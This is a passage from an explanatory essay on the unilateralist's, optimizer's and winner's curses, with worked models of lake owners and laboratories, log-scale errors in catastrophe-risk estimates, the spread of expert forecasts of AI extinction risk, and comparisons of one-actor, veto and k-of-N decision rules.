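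To see how far this could mislead, Bastani and colleagues simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities, in which no assignment could beat a random one. A published method still estimated employment gains of about 60%, within the 22–75% range that studies of real programmes had reported. The gains in real programmes may still be real, because one of the teams behind those studies, after hearing the criticism privately, established gains with a method that does not rely on a model's predictions.

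Splitting the data doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the benefit of a drug rises steadily with the dose to 100 points at 99% of the maximum dose, then drops to zero at the maximum. A straight line fitted to evenly spread doses is typically off by only about 6 points, but it predicts a benefit of 99.5 points at the maximum dose. An analyst who relies on it would therefore choose the maximum dose, which has no benefit. A second line fitted to new data would make the same error. More flexible models pull their predictions towards zero where data are sparse, which can make a poor treatment look better than it is, so this shrinkage can itself cause a winner's curse. The problem arises mainly when a model tailors decisions to individuals or predicts far beyond its data. For a short list of treatments, each tested directly, ordinary averages are unbiased and the usual corrections work.

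### Overestimates without a contest

A single option can disappoint in the same way. In economics, a satisficer accepts whatever is good enough instead of looking for the best. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes how people overvalue an uncertain prospect when they accept it because its estimate exceeds a threshold. Errors average zero over all estimates, but they are higher on average among estimates that pass the threshold than among those that fail, so the average error among those that pass must be above zero.

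At the lake, a single owner would release the harmful fish 16% of the time, and in those cases would have overestimated their value by $1.5 million on average. If the fish were worth $1 million to the district, the owner would release them 84% of the time. Those releases would be good decisions, but the owner would still have overestimated the fish's value by an average of $290,000.

Marks called the unilateralist's curse more general than the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse. The claim has some merit, because an option wins when its estimate exceeds the highest rival estimate, which acts as a threshold. But the argument requires the errors in the estimates to be independent. Suppose the estimates for two equally good options depend on the same assumption, and a mistake in it moves the second estimate twice as far as the first. If the assumption is too pessimistic, both estimates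 are too low, and the first option wins because its estimate is closer to the true value. If the assumption is too optimistic, the second option wins, with an estimate that is too high by twice as much as the first. The first option is therefore always undervalued when it wins, yet the average winner is still overvalued, as Smith and Winkler's theorem requires.

The optimizer's curse theorem also covers a fixed threshold. Declining a prospect is like choosing a second option whose value is known exactly and equals the threshold. Declining brings no disappointment, so all the disappointment must come from accepted prospects. The optimizer's curse is therefore at least as general as the satisficer's, and Marks's claim is too strong.

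People who discover the threshold effect in their own records can overreact. *Naive Calibration* (2022) models an entrepreneur who compares the estimates for accepted projects with their results, concludes that the estimates are inflated, and demands a higher estimate from the next project. The higher threshold makes the accepted projects look even more inflated, so the entrepreneur raises it again. Suppose true values and errors both average zero and have a standard deviation of $1 million. The best policy is to accept every project with an estimate above zero, even though the accepted projects will earn on average $564,000 less than estimated. If the entrepreneur raises the threshold to $564,000, the average shortfall grows to $755,000. The threshold eventually settles at about $870,000, where the firm accepts 27% of projects instead of half and earns 17% less. Shrinkage would have halved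 every estimate and left the threshold at zero.

### The three curses side by side

Each lake owner compares an estimate with a fixed threshold, as the satisficer does, but several owners are estimating the same thing, as the bidders are. The table compares the three main curses in their basic form.

| | Winner's curse | Optimizer's curse | Unilateralist's curse |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Several bidders' estimates of one object | One decision maker's estimates of several options | Several actors' estimates of one action |
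| Who sees the estimates | Each bidder sees only their own | The decision maker sees all of them | Each actor sees only their own |
| What decides the outcome | The highest bid | The highest estimate | Whether any estimate is above zero |
| What is lost | The winner's money or expected profit | The accuracy of the forecast, and sometimes a better option | Part of the common good |
| Who bears the loss | The winner, while the seller gains from any overpayment | The decision maker | Everyone the action affects |

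The optimizer has the advantage of seeing all the estimates. The lake owner with an estimate of +$0.2 million did not know that the other four were negative. If the five owners had averaged their estimates and acted on the result, the chance of releasing the fish would have been about 1% instead of 58%.

### What does not carry over

When a manager's estimates are equally noisy and all the options share one prior, the optimizer's curse distorts the forecast but not the choice among options. Shrinkage pulls every estimate towards the same point by the same factor, so their order stays the same. The statistics blogger's post *The optimizer's curse* likewise stresses that the problem is an overly optimistic forecast, not a bad decision. If the prior mean is $10 million and the shrinkage factor is 0.5, a manager who picked the project with an estimate of $11.2 million should still pick it, but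 should expect only $10.6 million. The correction would change the decision if the project cost $10.8 million and the manager could turn it down.

In the unilateralist's curse, a large enough overestimate changes what happens, because it moves an actor from holding back to going ahead.

Shrinkage cannot prevent this as well if each owner's prior is centred on zero. The posterior mean is then the estimate multiplied by a positive factor, so a positive estimate stays positive however small the factor is. The owner with an estimate of +$0.2 million might shrink it to +$0.1 million or +$0.01 million, but would still release the fish. The risk with five owners would remain 58%.

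The remedy fails here because each actor has seen only one of the estimates that determine the outcome. A manager's posterior mean already accounts for all the estimates, so learning that an option ranked first doesn't change it. An owner's posterior mean accounts for only one, so it would fall if the owner learned that the other four had all made lower estimates of the same fish.

Shrinkage fully corrects the highest estimate when one manager compares five separate projects, but not when five actors estimate the same action. If the true values and the errors both average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, shrinkage halves every estimate. The manager's highest estimate averages 1.64, and shrinkage reduces it to 0.82, which is the chosen project's average true value. The five actors' highest estimate averages 1.16 and shrinks to 0.58, but the action's average value is zero, because one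 actor always has the highest estimate, whether the action is good or bad. To remove the remaining 0.58, that actor would also have to allow for being the most optimistic of the five.

A prior centred away from zero does change what the actors do. If every lake owner expected new species to do $1 million of harm on average, and moved their own estimate halfway towards that figure, an owner would release the fish only if their original estimate was above +$1 million. The risk with five owners would fall to 11%, just as it would if every owner guessed $1 million too low. If they all expected new species to bring $1 million of benefit, an owner would release the fish if their original estimate was above −$1 million, and the risk with five owners would be 97%.

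## What if risk estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten or more?

If one expert puts the risk of a catastrophe at 10% and another at 0.1%, they are about 10 percentage points apart, as are two experts who say 50% and 60%. But the first two estimates differ by a factor of 100, and the second two by a factor of only 1.2. A logarithmic scale shows this difference because each step on it, called an order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.

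Forecasters often estimate the risk of a catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that would lead to it, so the errors in those probabilities tend to multiply too. If there are four steps, and the estimate for each is typically off by a factor of two, independently of the others, the estimate of the overall risk is typically off by a factor of four. On a logarithmic scale the errors add, and the sum of many independent errors tends to follow a normal distribution. It is therefore reasonable to first model the logarithm of each estimate as the logarithm of the true risk plus a normal error.

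### Ten laboratories and a 10% risk

Suppose ten laboratories could each run an experiment with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. They all agree that its benefits would justify a risk of up to 1%, and each will run it if its own estimate is below that. A laboratory will wrongly run the experiment if it underestimates the risk by more than a factor of ten. The formula for the lake owners still applies, except that the lowest estimate now determines whether anyone runs the experiment.

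| Typical error | Chance that a given laboratory goes ahead | Chance that at least one of ten does | Typical lowest estimate of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an order of magnitude (a factor of 3.2) | 2.3% | 21% | 1.7% |
| One order (a factor of 10) | 15.9% | 82% | 0.29% |
| Two orders (a factor of 100) | 30.9% | 97.5% | 0.008% |

If the estimates are typically off by a factor of ten, the lowest of the ten is about 35 times too low, so the most optimistic laboratory would believe it was well within the limit.

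Only the ratio between the true risk and the acceptable risk matters, so the figures would be the same for a true risk of 1% and an acceptable risk of 0.1%. The model produces some estimates above 100%. Using the logarithm of the odds avoids this and lowers the 82% only to 80%.

### Unbiased on which scale?

An estimate can be unbiased on the logarithmic scale but biased as a probability. Suppose the true risk is 1%, and two forecasters put it at 0.1% and 10%. One is ten times too low and the other ten times too high, so their errors cancel on the logarithmic scale, but the average of their estimates is 5.05%, about five times the true risk. If errors are normally distributed on the logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the average estimate of a small risk is about 14 times the true risk.

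The reverse case, where most estimates are too low and a few are far too high, is more dangerous. Suppose the true risk is 10%, nine of the ten laboratories estimate 0.5%, and the tenth estimates 95.5%. The average is 10%, so the estimates are unbiased as probabilities, but nine laboratories run the experiment. In the normal model with a typical error of one order of magnitude, the estimates would all have to be divided by 14 to make them unbiased as probabilities. A typical laboratory would then put the 10% risk at 0.7%, and at least one of the ten would almost certainly go ahead. Estimates that are right on average therefore give little protection when each actor compares a single estimate with a limit.

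The distinction also matters to a laboratory that is unsure of its own estimate. If it thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, the chance of a catastrophe is 5.05%, and it should not run the experiment. The midpoint on the logarithmic scale is 1%, which would make the decision look borderline.

### When very large errors are common

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal curve but far more common under distributions with a heavy tail. How quickly the largest error grows with the number of actors depends on how quickly the tail thins out.

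In an exponential tail, the chance of exceeding a given error falls by the same factor each time the error increases by a fixed amount, so the largest error grows by a fixed amount each time the number of actors is multiplied by ten. In a power-law tail, the chance falls by the same factor each time the error doubles, so the largest error grows as a power of the number of actors. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve, has a power-law tail. Doubling a large error makes it about eight times rarer, so the largest error roughly doubles when there are eight times as many actors.

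The next table gives the median of the largest error, in standard deviations. All three distributions are symmetrical and have the same standard deviation.

| Number of actors | Normal | Exponential tails | Student's t, three degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| 1 million | 4.8 | 9.5 | 67 |

With only ten actors, the heavy-tailed distribution typically gives the smallest of the three. Its rare huge errors account for so much of the variance that most of the rest must be smaller than errors from a normal distribution. Half of normally distributed errors are within 0.67 standard deviations of zero, while half of the heavy-tailed ones are within 0.44.

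Heavy tails therefore make some wrong actions less likely and others more likely, depending on how far the true value is on the wrong side of the limit.

| Distance from the limit, in standard deviations | One actor, normal | One actor, Student's t | Ten actors, normal | Ten actors, Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 9.1% | 82.2% | 61.4% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 20.6% | 18.5% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.69% | 1.3% | 6.7% |
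| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.16% | 0.0003% | 1.6% |

The normal and heavy-tailed distributions give the same risk at about 2.1 standard deviations. Beyond that, the risk is higher with heavy tails, and at five standard deviations a mistake is more than 5,000 times as likely as under the normal distribution. If errors are normally distributed, ten actors are very unlikely to take a plainly terrible action, but heavy tails leave some risk however bad the action is.

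This comparison assumes that someone knows the standard deviation, which is hard to measure when much of it comes from rare errors. People are more likely to judge accuracy from ordinary errors. If the two distributions were instead matched so that the middle half of their errors covered the same range, heavy tails would raise the chance that one actor goes wrong from 16% to 17% at one of the normal curve's standard deviations, and from 0.13% to 2.1% at three.

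### Why an extreme estimate can mean so little

With normal errors, shrinkage moves every estimate towards the prior by the same proportion, so a more extreme estimate always changes the conclusion more. But the statistician Philip Dawid showed in 1973 that if the errors have heavy tails and the prior has light ones, the conclusion eventually moves back to the prior as an observation becomes very large. An enormous error then explains the observation better than an enormous true value does.

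Suppose past experience suggests a risk of about one in 1,000, with a normal spread of one order of magnitude, and a new estimate has a typical error of the same size. The table shows the central value of the updated risk, averaged on the logarithmic scale, for three possible new estimates.

| New estimate | Conclusion if errors are normal | Conclusion if errors follow Student's t |
|---|---|---|
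| One in a million | One in 32,000 | One in 33,000 |
| One in 100 million | One in 320,000 | One in 10,000 |
| One in 10 trillion | One in 100 million | One in 2,600 |

When the errors have heavier tails than the true risks, an estimate of one in 10 trillion is less reassuring than an estimate of one in a million. No single estimate, however low, can lower the central conclusion about the risk by more than a factor of about 30. If the highest acceptable risk were one in 100,000, a laboratory that understood its errors would need further evidence before going ahead. If instead the true risks had heavy tails and the errors were normal, the laboratory should largely believe an extreme estimate.

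### When the argument itself is wrong

Large errors can come from a mistake in reasoning, which no amount of careful measurement would reveal. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a safety report gives the probability of catastrophe only on the assumption that its argument is sound. The full probability is:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

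In their example, a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, with a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The full probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

The chance of a flaw in the report may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cited an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 of them would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Physicists may do better, but the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored a reaction involving lithium-7.

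Physicists had also worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk itself. The argument did have a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed after the collider had been running for five years. It relied partly on the survival of planets and stars, but people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. Their corrected limit was below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion was still reassuring.

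The most important quantity is the probability of a catastrophe if the argument fails, and for most new risks nobody knows it. Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which some feared would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They claimed only that nobody had shown it to be that low, not that it was higher.

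A smaller number from the same argument would barely lower the full risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists who assessed the collider, cited probabilities below 10^−40 in a talk. With the one in 1,000 figures above, the full risk would be about one in a million whether the argument gave one in a billion or 10^−40. An independent second argument would help much more, because both would have to fail. Mangano and Steven Giddings took this approach in their analysis. They argued that black holes would decay, that any stable ones could not shed their electric charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see.

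A flawed argument can overstate a moderate risk as easily as understate it, so allowing for flaws might only change an estimate of 10% to 10.001%. But when an argument gives one in a billion, almost any other answer is higher. Ord and colleagues also considered the possibility that their own argument was wrong. Even with a 90% chance that it was, and that readers should take such reports at face value, the one in a billion would become about one in 10 million.

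Flawed arguments give the errors in risk estimates a heavy tail, since most estimates are fairly accurate but a few could be wrong by any amount. Suppose each of ten laboratories independently has a 1% chance of relying on a flawed argument that makes a disastrous experiment look safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 9.6%, however disastrous the experiment is, and any that does has relied on a flawed argument.

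### How widely do estimates of AI risk differ?

Many people have published probabilities for the risk from AI. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI is to kill more than 10% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. According to its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Two people who agree about everything else could therefore differ fivefold in their estimates because they expect AI to progress at different speeds.

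Medians hide most of the disagreement. It is clearest in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) estimated the chance of human extinction. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, converted 163 answers about AI into annual risks. Seven were exactly zero. Among the rest, the 95th percentile was 489,000 times the 5th. Over the period to 2100, those two percentiles correspond to risks of 37% and about one in a million.

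The low estimates were much further from the median than the high ones. The 95th percentile was 46 times the median, while the 5th was about 1/11,000 of it. A wide spread among the low estimates is more worrying because underestimating risk leads actors to take dangerous actions. The seven estimates of zero are an extreme case, because someone who sees no risk will accept any action with a benefit.

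*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side's forecasters materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a later project with 22 participants, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

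AI researchers are also divided. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, and between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for one survey question, about extinction or permanent disempowerment. The audience at the Harvard University event gave a mean of 50.5% before it began, but people who attend a talk on AI catastrophe are not a random sample, and the question was slightly different.

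### How much of the spread is error?

If two estimates of the same risk differ by a factor of 100, at least one must be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The groups at 20% and 0.12% differ by a factor of 167, so at least one is wrong by a factor of about 13 or more. This assumes that there is one true risk. For a one-off event, the true risk could mean the probability that an ideal analysis of all the available evidence would give, much as Smith and Winkler defined an option's true value.

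Some of the spread has other causes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by well-known researchers, from 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, but warns that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some other existential catastrophe. People also have different values, so they disagree about whether a future run by machines would be a catastrophe. These differences explain less of the spread in the tournament, where everyone answered the same question about extinction.

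The way people express small probabilities may explain more. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public for a percentage, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. When they asked the same people for odds of "1 in X", after giving examples such as death by lightning, the median was one in 30 million. Those people's opinions about AI can't have changed that much between the two questionnaires. Experts' answers probably vary less with the wording, but Ezra Karger, who led the tournament, said in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of such low probabilities.

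Disagreement can also understate error, because it doesn't reflect the mistakes that all forecasters share or each forecaster's own uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that across all their questions about AI, disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

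Track records have not yet shown whether experts or superforecasters are closer to the truth. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared their forecasts on 38 questions settled by mid-2025 and found that the two groups did about equally well overall.

Actors may also differ in how much risk they will accept. In September 2026, CBS News reported that a senior Anthropic researcher had put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, after a colleague resigned over similar concerns (*Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). People with similar fears can evidently make different choices. If the ten laboratories' limits varied around 1% by a typical factor of three, the chance that one would run the experiment would rise from 82% to 87%. Better estimates would not stop a laboratory that knowingly accepts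 a 10% risk, because it has not made an estimation error.

The tournament's spread corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.7 orders of magnitude, assuming a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale. If all of it were independent error, at least one of the ten laboratories would run the experiment 96% of the time. If only a quarter of the variance were error, the chance would still be 72%. It would fall below about 40% only if differences in definitions and wording accounted for more than 85% of the variance.

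## When does letting any one actor decide do net harm, and when does letting any one actor veto?

A rule about who may act applies to good actions as well as bad ones, so a fair test has to count both. Suppose the five lake owners consider many species of fish over the years. The species' true values are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1 million. Each owner's estimate has an independent error of the same typical size, and every owner is naive, releasing any species whose estimated value is above zero.

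### Three yardsticks

Whether letting any one owner act does harm depends on the alternative. If nobody released fish, the district would gain and lose nothing. If one owner, picked at random, decided for all five, the district would gain $282,000 per species on average. Someone with perfect knowledge would release every good species and no bad ones, for an average gain of $399,000. When any of the five can act, the average gain is $211,000, which is much better than a ban but worse than letting one owner decide for all.

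Bostrom and colleagues compared naive agents with all-knowing ones, and with agents following a deliberately arbitrary norm that lets only the tallest person able to act decide. Height has nothing to do with judgement, so the norm only cuts the number of deciders to one, yet with five agents it greatly reduced the losses from harmful initiatives. They did not recommend the norm, because it does not protect against the tallest person's own errors and few people would accept it.

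### What free action earns

For an action with true value V, the average payoff is V multiplied by the chance that someone takes it. A note in Bostrom and colleagues' working paper gives this as V × [1 − F(−V)^N]. If the true value varies from case to case, the payoff of the rule is the average of this expression over all the candidate actions:

one-actor payoff = average of V × [1 − F(−V)^N]

If every actor has a veto instead, an action goes ahead only when all N favour it:

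unanimity payoff = average of V × [1 − F(−V)]^N

At the lake, the two rules earn the same amount.

| Number of owners | Average gain per species under either rule | Share released if any owner can act | Share released if all must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $282,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | $282,000 | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | $257,000 | 75% | 25% |
| 5 | $211,000 | 83% | 17% |
| 10 | $144,000 | 91% | 9% |
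| 30 | $66,000 | 97% | 3% |
| 100 | $25,000 | 99% | 1% |

An owner holds back when the true value is lower than the negative of their error. So all N owners hold back only when the true value is the lowest of N + 1 numbers (itself and the N negated errors). Here all of these numbers come from the same distribution, so this happens with probability 1/(N + 1).

As the number of owners grows, the one-actor rule ends up releasing every candidate, so its payoff tends to the candidates' average value, while unanimity ends up releasing none, so its payoff tends to zero. The average value in this example is also zero, so under both rules the owners' knowledge eventually adds nothing to the payoff.

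Adding a second owner doesn't change the expected payoff here under either rule. If p is the chance that one owner approves a species, the chance that at least one of two approves is 2p − p², and the chance that both do is p². These add up to 2p, so the payoffs of the two rules add up to twice what a single owner earns. Since the two payoffs are equal here, each must equal the single owner's $282,000.

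### A veto is the mirror image

An example with two species shows why the payoffs match. One is worth $1 million to the district, and the other would cost it $1 million. If any of the five owners can act alone, someone almost certainly releases the good fish, but the chance that someone releases the bad one is 57.8%. The average gain from the pair is $421,000. If all five must agree, they almost never release the bad fish, but they release the good one only 42.2% of the time. The average gain is again $421,000.

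When the true values and the errors are both spread symmetrically around zero, every harmful action has a beneficial counterpart of equal size. The chance that everyone rejects the harmful action equals the chance that everyone approves the beneficial one. Bostrom and colleagues therefore treat "spoiling" a good initiative as the same problem with the sign reversed. Under a veto, the most pessimistic estimate determines the outcome, and it falls further below the true value as the group grows.

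The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can each veto any non-procedural resolution. In 2011 the United States vetoed a draft condemning Israeli settlements in Palestinian territory, arguing that it would impede peace talks. Bostrom and colleagues accept that some vetoes reflect national interests, but others may reflect different estimates of the common good. If the five members judged independently and cared only about the common good, a resolution whose benefit equalled their typical error would avoid a veto only 42% of the time.

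### When the candidates are mostly good or mostly bad

Letting any one actor decide and letting any one actor veto lead to different outcomes only when the actors disagree. In those cases, the action goes ahead under the one-actor rule and is blocked under the veto rule. The one-actor rule therefore gives better results than the veto rule if the actions that divide the actors are beneficial on average, and worse results if they are harmful on average.

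In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), the economists Sah and Stiglitz derived this condition for two people reviewing projects. They called an organisation a "polyarchy" if either person could accept a project alone and a "hierarchy" if both had to accept it. Their *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) covers any number of reviewers and shows that a better pool of projects improves the polyarchy's performance relative to the hierarchy's.

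The same thing happens at the lake when the average value of a species is not zero. The table gives the average gain per species in thousands of dollars, with five owners and the same spread of values and errors as before.

| Average value of a species | One owner decides alone | Any of five can act | All five must agree | Perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | −20 | −220 | 31 | 83 |
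| −500 | 84 | −65 | 88 | 198 |
| 0 | 282 | 211 | 211 | 399 |
| 500 | 584 | 588 | 435 | 698 |
| 1,000 | 980 | 1,031 | 780 | 1,083 |

Compared with a ban, letting any of the five owners act does net harm once the average species is worth less than about −$360,000. With 100 owners the break-even point is about −$27,000, because they release nearly every species. Even a single naive owner does net harm below about −$870,000, because that owner ignores that most species are bad.

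The veto breaks even at the same distance from zero, but on the positive side. If the average species is worth more than about $360,000, the district would do better to release every species unexamined than to give all five owners a veto. Once the average approaches $500,000, letting any of the five act is better than leaving the decision to one owner, because the extra owners mostly release good species that one owner would have wrongly rejected.

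Vetoes also work better than freedom to act when the actors approve projects too easily, but worse when they are too cautious. Suppose half of all projects would gain $1 million and the other half would lose $1 million. Two lenient reviewers each independently approve 90% of the good projects and 40% of the bad ones. They disagree on 18% of the good projects and 48% of the bad ones, so requiring both to approve earns more per project ($325,000) than letting either one go ahead alone ($175,000). If the reviewers are strict, and each approves only 60% of the good projects and 10% of the bad ones, the payoffs are reversed, and letting either one go ahead earns more.

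### When harms are larger than benefits

An action that does lasting damage can do much more harm than a good action of the same apparent size would do good, while a mistake that is quickly undone does less harm. The next table multiplies the damage from every harmful species, but keeps the average value in the original calculation at zero and each owner's decisions unchanged. The gains are again in thousands of dollars per species, with five owners.

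| Damage from harmful species | One owner decides alone | Any of five can act | All five must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth as large | 335 | 380 | 212 |
| As before | 282 | 211 | 211 |
| Twice as large | 224 | 24 | 211 |
| Three times as large | 165 | −163 | 210 |

If the owners could remove a harmful fish after it had done a tenth of its damage, letting any one owner act would earn them 95% of what they would earn with perfect knowledge. If the damage were more than about 2.1 times as large as first assumed, letting any one owner act would be worse than a ban. The payoff from requiring unanimity barely changes in either case, because five owners almost never all approve a harmful fish.

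Reversing an action has its own drawbacks. Bostrom and colleagues mention the resources spent on undoing mistakes, harm that occurs before anyone notices it, and the possibility that some actors will keep redoing what others undo. Vetoes can also be hard to reverse, but a group that rejects a species can usually release it next year, whereas it may be unable to recall one it has already released.

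### Evidence from mutual funds

Companies rarely record the good projects they turned down, so it is hard to compare the two rules in practice. Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, avoided this problem by studying 609 American mutual funds, which have to report their holdings every quarter. In some funds, each manager bought stocks independently for part of the portfolio. In others, the managers decided together, and some funds had only one manager.

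The funds made 153,457 purchases over ten quarters from late 2004. Csaszar counted a purchase as a mistake if the stock did worse in the next quarter than the average stock the fund could have chosen. He counted good stocks that a fund left out as missed opportunities. To allow for differences between markets, he compared each fund with 100,000 simulated portfolios drawn from the stocks it had recently held.

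As Sah and Stiglitz's model predicts, funds that required more agreement bought fewer stocks, made fewer bad purchases and missed more good ones. The result is notable because stock returns are so unpredictable. But Csaszar had to infer how managers worked from published fund descriptions, and assumed they decided jointly when a description named several managers without saying how they coordinated. The study shows only that the two rules lead to opposite mistakes, and which mistake does more harm depends on the decision.

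### Has acting alone mostly done good?

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people acting for the common good should act alone less often, to the point where the curse disappears. They admit that following it throughout history might not have made the world better, because mavericks and dissidents brought about much of what people now see as progress. In their 2013 draft, they gave the example of Galileo, who under this principle perhaps should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun, an implication they called embarrassing.

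Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, goes further and argues that unilateral action has been good for society overall. In the payoff formula, this is a claim about the average value of the actions people consider, and it could be true in most areas of life without contradicting the formula.

A good historical record would also be weaker evidence than it seems, because it would show only that unilateral action beats doing nothing, and the curse is a shortfall relative to better ways of deciding. The record would also cover the actions people took, which are better on average than the ones they considered. If the average species at the lake did $250,000 of harm, the district would still gain $59,000 for each species that five naive owners considered. A historian could fairly conclude that their releases had done good, but giving each owner a veto would have done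 more good.

It is sometimes hard to judge whether one person's decision to act did net harm. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a uranium chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion, and at first told nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which according to Bostrom and colleagues set off Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. The case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer often praised for acting on his own judgement, supports letting one person veto. In 1983 he dismissed a warning of American missiles as a false alarm, stopping a process that could have led to a nuclear launch.

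Bostrom and colleagues suggest that unilateral successes may be easier to remember because they were larger but rarer than the failures. That doesn't settle whether unilateral action does net harm, which depends on the size of the gains and losses as well as their frequency. If one project in ten gains $20 million and the other nine lose $1 million each, the average project gains $1.1 million and everyone should feel free to try. If the successful project gains only $5 million, the average project loses $400,000, even though the success rate is the same.

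The 2013 draft also considers whether the good record was luck. A bad strategy would be unlikely to keep succeeding over many separate bets, but the results of different innovations may be so closely related that they amount to one large bet on science, which humanity happened to win. If so, a good record is weak evidence about the next action.

Their more convincing reply is that people in the past were too deferential to authority. Such people would have resembled the strict reviewers, who do better when either can act, so the curse may have partly offset their caution. Removing the curse but not the deference would then have made things worse. Bostrom and colleagues think this bias has weakened since the Enlightenment, because scientists now win prizes for originality, but they don't measure it.

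### Who should have voted on the Pentagon Papers?

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most others with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them would be wrong. If Ellsberg had followed an imagined vote among them, he would have kept quiet, which many people would consider a bad result.

In the model, the colleagues' silence is evidence that the leak would do harm only if they judged independently and with the same common good in mind. But people with high-level security clearances may share assumptions and loyalties, and may fear prison. Bostrom and colleagues suggest including outsiders in the imaginary vote, since many might have favoured the leak. Outsiders could not judge documents they had never seen, but a note in the 2013 draft proposes imagining how they would vote if they knew the contents.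 Including them changes whose estimates count but not the payoff formula.

The draft's other example is a cartel of mafia bosses, each of whom can destroy it by pulling out. If they learned to defer to one another for what they saw as the common good, they would cooperate better and everyone else would suffer. A rule that raises a group's payoff is good for society only if the group and society value the same things.

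### When someone else will catch the mistake

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument and asks where it matters in practice. He imagines a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug but also flags possible side effects. Many other researchers are running similar searches, so the curse applies. Armstrong thinks the researcher should go ahead anyway, because drug development has many later stages designed to find side effects.

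Suppose five laboratories could each put a molecule forward, and each independently does so for 80% of good molecules and 20% of harmful ones. At least one laboratory puts forward nearly all the good molecules and 67% of the harmful ones. If later trials then stop 99% of the harmful molecules and 10% of the good ones, patients get 90% of the good drugs and fewer than 1% of the harmful ones. If all five laboratories had to agree before a molecule went to trials, patients would get only 29% of the good drugs. Sah and Stiglitz showed that combining the two rules in enough layers of review can make screening almost perfect, as long as each reviewer does better than chance. In practice, the cost of reviewing limits the number of layers.

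Armstrong makes a similar point about entrepreneurs. Most people may be right that a particular new business will fail, and its founder should take the warning seriously, but society still benefits when many founders try. That benefit again depends on the average value being positive and on failures staying small.

Armstrong lists three situations in which the curse deserves serious attention: small chances of extreme harm, areas with weak regulation, and new technologies. When companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, governments were poorly equipped to detect or control pollution, so nobody was likely to catch a designer's mistake. He places future artificial intelligence in all three categories.

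He also doubts that a single city would spray sulphates into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, although many could afford to, because countries usually negotiate over such things until the powerful ones at least grudgingly agree. Bostrom and colleagues have less confidence in existing institutions. Where no international law applies, obeying national law leaves the same problem among countries, because the one with the most favourable estimate is the most likely to permit the action.

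## How many actors should have to agree?

Under a k-of-N rule, an action goes ahead if at least k of the N actors favour it. The rule ranges from k = 1, where any actor can act alone, to k = N, where every actor has a veto.

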